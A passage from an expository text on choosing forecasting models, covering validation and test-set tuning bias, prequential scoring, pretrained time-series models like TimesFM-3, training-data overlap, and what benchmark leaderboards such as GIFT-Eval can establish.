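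A fresh test period removes this bias from the reported error, because a model that was lucky in November is no more likely to be lucky in March, but it doesn't improve the choice of model. If the true differences between candidates are smaller than the noise, the forecaster has chosen more or less at random, although the best candidate would have been only slightly better.

Like AIC and BIC, validation relies on the future resembling the past. Xue tested the effect of a wider search with 96 network configurations on artificial data in which the relationship between the inputs later changed. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 96, the selected network's validation error fell from 0.068 to 0.038. Its error after the change fell from 0.760 to 0.606 with 16 candidates, then rose to 0.633 with 96. The final rise is small, and most of the error after the change has little to do with the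 search. Across the 96 configurations, validation error was almost uncorrelated with error after the change.

### Tuning on the test set

The test period is no longer a fair test if the forecaster also uses it to choose settings. Sun, Wu and Boning (2025), in *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need*, report that researchers often do this in published comparisons of forecasting networks. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026), a study of financial volatility, chooses the best of nine architectures on the same period it uses to evaluate them, though it discloses this.

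Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the look-back length (how much history the network reads) on validation data and report the mean and standard deviation of ten training runs. They compared three networks on seven datasets and four forecast horizons. Their own simple network had the lowest error in 19 of the 28 cases when they chose the look-back length on the test set, and in 24 when they chose it on validation data.

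The average effect was small, but some individual scores changed a lot. On one set of hourly data from electricity transformers, with a horizon of 720 hours, a network called iTransformer had an error of 0.733 with the look-back length that validation selected. Its error was 0.516, almost a third lower, with the length that did best on the test set, even though the search covered only four lengths. The simple network's error was 0.436 either way.

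The remedy covers only one setting and uses a single validation period. Sun and colleagues accept that rolling-origin evaluation would be more rigorous, but consider it too complex and resource-intensive for most researchers to adopt.

### Prequential scoring

Testing on later data also has an exact connection with BIC. Suppose a forecaster predicts each value of a series in turn, and scores each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that followed. Philip Dawid named this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential", in 1984. The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step forecast probabilities, as the coin example showed earlier. Each forecast averages over the posterior for the parameters θ at that date:

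p(yₜ | earlier data) = ∫ p(yₜ | θ, earlier data) p(θ | earlier data) dθ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the total of the one-step log scores equals the log marginal likelihood.

BIC therefore approximates minus twice a total out-of-sample score. Unlike BIC's approximation, the identity also holds for a network with flat directions or more weights than observations. But averaging over the posterior of a large network at every date is rarely feasible. A forecaster can instead retrain one network at each date and add up its log scores. This total still measures out-of-sample accuracy, but it no longer equals the log marginal likelihood. For exchange rates, Kuan and Liu used a score of this kind, predictive stochastic complexity, which has squared errors in place of log scores.

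The total also depends on when the scoring starts, because early forecasts suffer more from estimation error. In a correct model, the loss from estimation error, averaged over a series of 1,000 observations, is about the same as for a model fitted to 145 observations. Averaged over only the last 500 forecasts, it is the same as for a model fitted to about 720. A forecaster who will use a model fitted to all 1,000 should therefore prefer the later scores. Chi and colleagues used 20 years of training data for their first forecast.

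## Choosing among pretrained forecasting models

A forecaster can skip training by using a pretrained forecasting model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of time series. She gives the model the history of a new series, and it returns a forecast without being fitted to that series. Developers call this zero-shot forecasting.

Google released one such model, TimesFM-3, on 31 August 2026. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how it works. The model rescales the history, cuts it into blocks of 32 values and turns each block into a vector. Twenty layers then combine information across the blocks, and the model outputs nine quantiles for each future date, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The median is the point forecast. The model uses the same weights for every series.

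TimesFM-3 has about 330 million weights. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) present five models from the software company Datadog, ranging from 4 million to 2.5 billion weights. They also mention a competitor, Timer-S1, which has 8.3 billion weights but uses only 750 million at a time. *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting* (2026) lists 231 million weights for TimesFM 2.5, 119 million for Chronos-2 and 11 million for Moirai-2.

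### What an information criterion would say

In AIC and BIC, k is the number of parameters estimated from the series being forecast, which is zero for a pretrained model used without fine-tuning. Both criteria therefore reduce to −2 ln L. Counting every weight would instead give TimesFM-3 an AIC penalty of about 660 million points on any series. Omitting the penalty is correct if the developers fixed the weights without using the series, because the in-sample score is too good only when the same data were used for fitting. The likelihood is then a product of out-of-sample one-step forecasts, and the whole history can serve as test data.

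Suppose a forecaster compares a pretrained model with an AR(3) on the same 100 dates, assuming normal errors for both. The only parameter she estimates for the pretrained model is its error variance, so it has k = 1, while the AR(3) has k = 5. The AR(3) needs an SSE at least 7.7 per cent lower to have the lower AIC.

In practice, she would run a backtest (a rolling-origin evaluation on her own series) and score the quantiles or the absolute errors. Many current models output quantiles rather than a full density, so they have no likelihood, but a backtest can still score them. It needs no penalty, for the same reason as before, and it takes little compute because the model isn't retrained at each date. Choosing the best of many pretrained models still introduces some selection bias.

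Fine-tuning, which continues training on the user's own data, removes this advantage. A common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A four-megabyte adapter holds about a million weights at four bytes each, so k rises from almost zero to about a million. The effective number of parameters is probably far lower, because fine-tuning usually stops after a short run. But nobody knows that number in advance, so the forecaster again has to hold back later data for testing.

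### Overlap with the training data

A pretrained model can't be tested fairly on past values of a series that was in its training data, and the user may not know whether it was. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 models. Of 401 datasets, only 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training or fine-tuning data. Overlaps are hard to spot because researchers rename, rescale and resample datasets. For example, one collection of Australian electricity data circulates under two names, with the values in one version divided by 1,000.

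AIC's approximation suggests that overlap improves a score very little on average. The gap per observation is k/n, which is about 0.0003 for TimesFM-3, trained on more than a trillion values, compared with 0.05 for the AR(3) above. But the conditions for this approximation don't hold, and an average can hide a few series that appeared many times in training.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured the effect on daily rainfall forecasts in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* They compared 299 stretches of data from gauges in the training files of Chronos, an earlier family of models, with 300 from nearby gauges outside those files. The gauges in the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After they adjusted for this, the largest advantage consistent with the data was 5 to 6 per cent of the loss. The study could reliably detect only advantages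 of 11.5 per cent or more, and it covered only rainfall.

They also planted copies of rainfall series in a training set and continued training six models on it. Exact copies became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, except in Moirai, which showed no sign of memorising them after 320. They estimate that the original Chronos training covered each day of the rainfall records about once. TimesFM also improved at forecasting series after training on near-copies or on mixtures that contained them.

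Training on related series from the test period can reduce a model's error even if the model never trains on the test series itself. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment on forecasting metro ridership in Madrid in 2024, where training on bus, road and train data from the test period cut the average error from 439 to 248. In their own experiment, a small network forecast the S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. When its training data for seven other share indices ran to the end of 2020 instead of December 2019, the average error up to the start of May fell from 217 to 190. After that there was almost no difference.

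A firm's private sales figures are unlikely to be in a public training set, but series in that set may reflect the same pandemic or recession. Meyer and colleagues therefore want all test data to be more recent than the training data of every model compared. This severely restricts tests on monthly data. The dated public sources that TimesFM-3's developers list end in November 2023, which leaves about three years of monthly values by the end of 2026.

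### GIFT-Eval

Most users start from a public benchmark, and GIFT-Eval (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) has the most entries. It contains 144,000 series from seven fields, including energy, sales and health care. It has 97 configurations, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and forecast horizon. It reserves the last tenth of each dataset for testing and divides that portion into successive windows, each as long as the horizon.

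The main error measure is now the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides the forecasts' average absolute error by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the history, which repeats the value from one season earlier. The leaderboard ranks all entries by MASE on each configuration, then sorts them by average rank. Until August 2025, it ranked them by a score for the whole forecast distribution, which the benchmark still calculates.

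Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, calculated how small a difference this ranking can detect. The 97 configurations come from only 28 datasets, and results within a dataset tend to be correlated. On 7 September 2026, two leading entries had to differ by about 6.8 rank places for the difference to be reliably detectable, while the typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 48 times as many datasets.

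An entry's average rank also depends on which other entries are included. That September, adding three new entries reversed the order of three existing ones whose forecasts had not changed. Averaging each entry's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast avoids this problem. By that measure, 16 or 17 entries were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, depending on the test. TimesFM-3 on its own was among them, although the top ten entries in the official ranking were all systems that choose or combine forecasts.

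Another benchmark, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), has 100 tasks, 46 of which include extra information such as prices or promotions. It reports both a rank-based score and an average error reduction. Developers must report any overlap between the tasks and their training data, and the benchmark then replaces the affected scores with those of an older model. Like GIFT-Eval, it relies on developers to report honestly and completely.

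### Combining and routing

TW3Cast is a router, a system that decides which models should forecast which data. Thierry and Rochet (2026), in *TW3Cast*, made every choice using only GIFT-Eval's training data:

1. Cut 100 to 600 backtest windows from the end of each configuration's training data, and use the rest to fine-tune versions of three pretrained models.
2. Run a "tournament" in which six public models, and sometimes blends of them, compete on the backtest windows.
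3. Use a fine-tuned model instead if it beats the tournament's winner on those windows. It can forecast alone or as part of a blend.
4. Record the choices in a table, freeze it and forecast the test windows.

A fine-tuned model can look more accurate in a backtest than it is if it was trained on the same series. In the tournament, such a model therefore has to beat the others by 12 per cent. This margin is a crude substitute for AIC's penalty, and with normal errors and 1,000 observations it equals the penalty for 128 parameters.

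On 14 September 2026, TW3Cast came third of 130 entries. The table gives average MASE ranks, where lower is better.

| System | All 97 configurations | The 27 that TW3Cast leaves to the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model in the pool | 33.8 | 28.1 |
| Tournament everywhere | 38.0 | 19.8 |
| Full TW3Cast | 19.4 | 19.7 |

Third place means little, because the entries just above and below had average ranks of 19.2 and 19.7. The improvement over the tournament is more informative. TW3Cast's choice beat the tournament on 69 of the other 70 configurations, which is unusually consistent for choices made by backtest. The median reduction in error was only 2 per cent, but many entries have almost the same error, so the average rank on these configurations improved from about 45 to 19. A user should therefore look at the errors before spending much on a better rank.

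Thierry and Rochet acknowledge that their method assumes the test period will resemble the end of the training period. Their thresholds may also suit this benchmark's mix of data better than others. TW3Cast ranked only eighth on the quality of its quantiles. On 30 configurations, its error was more than 10 per cent higher than that of the pool's best model, though nobody could have identified that model without the test data.

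TW3Cast gives the members of a blend equal weights, because estimating better weights often adds more error than the weights remove. The two entries ranked above it were agentic systems, a category that covers multi-step systems in which agents or language models generate or select forecasts. A search over many generated rules has the same selection bias as a search over networks. Xue chose the best of 120 forecasting rules by validation error on artificial data. The chosen rule's squared error rose from 0.02 to 0.61 after the relationship between the inputs changed.

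### Does a high rank carry over to other data?

A model's average rank is a poor guide to how well it will forecast a particular series. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) compared 14 models on GIFT-Eval's configurations. Chronos-2 had a median rank of third, but it came sixth or worse on a quarter of the configurations and last on at least one. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which picking four favourable datasets could make 46 per cent of models look like the best.

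Model rankings are stable when the data come from the same sources. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) made ten altered versions of GIFT-Eval's short-horizon data, and the rankings of seven models had an average correlation of 0.987 between versions. Rankings are less stable on new data. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), which scores twelve models on live data, the order changed from week to week, though some of that change must be noise.

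Accuracy on clean data may not carry over to faulty data either. *TS-Fault* (2026) ranked 21 models by the percentage increase in their errors when the data contained structured faults. TimesFM was second in accuracy on clean data but 18th in this ranking, which counts against models that start with small errors.

How a user runs a model can matter more than which leading model she picks. Sikder and Pillutla gave four models the last 512 values of each history instead of the longer histories in the benchmark's reference settings. The error rose by 15 per cent for two of the models and 6 per cent for a third, while errors across the top ten differed by 12 per cent. A user can draw up a shortlist from a benchmark, but to choose from it she needs to backtest the models with her own data and settings.

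### Where classical models still win

Both benchmarks include ARIMA and exponential smoothing models chosen automatically, normally by AICc, and the best pretrained models are much more accurate on average. On fev-bench, Chronos-2's MASE was about 23 per cent lower than that of a combination of classical models. Chronos-2 took 0.8 seconds per 100 series, compared with 147 seconds for the combination.

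Ebrahim and El-Kotory looked for exceptions by simulating 7,200 series from nine known processes, which rules out any overlap with the training data. They forecast 12 steps ahead from histories of 24 to 200 values. TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for any process and history length, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best for at least one combination.

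The classical methods failed worst on series with only two years of monthly data, where the automatic procedures chose models without a seasonal pattern. AICc's penalty would be enough to cause this in exponential smoothing. With 24 observations, adding a seasonal pattern to the simplest model raises k from 3 to 15 and the penalty from 7.2 to 90, so the seasonal model would have to cut the SSE by about 97 per cent to be chosen. A pretrained model doesn't have to estimate the pattern's 12 extra parameters from those 24 values, because it can draw on seasonal series from its training.

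With four or more years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3. This case favours ARIMA because the true model was among its candidates and it was given the season length. Classical models also did better at long horizons. Between 25 and 48 steps ahead, the three pretrained models tested wrongly forecast a decline in a series that had levelled off, and on the other processes automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst-case error. Khwaja and colleagues also list this long-horizon gap as an unsolved problem.

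For products that sell only occasionally, TimesFM-3 was no better than simple benchmarks based on past sales. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, it performed about as well as the entries ranked fifth to seventh, and worse than the top four. On 101 macroeconomic series, using only values from after the models' documented training data, the difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3's licence also forbids commercial use, so a firm would have to choose another pretrained model or a classical one.
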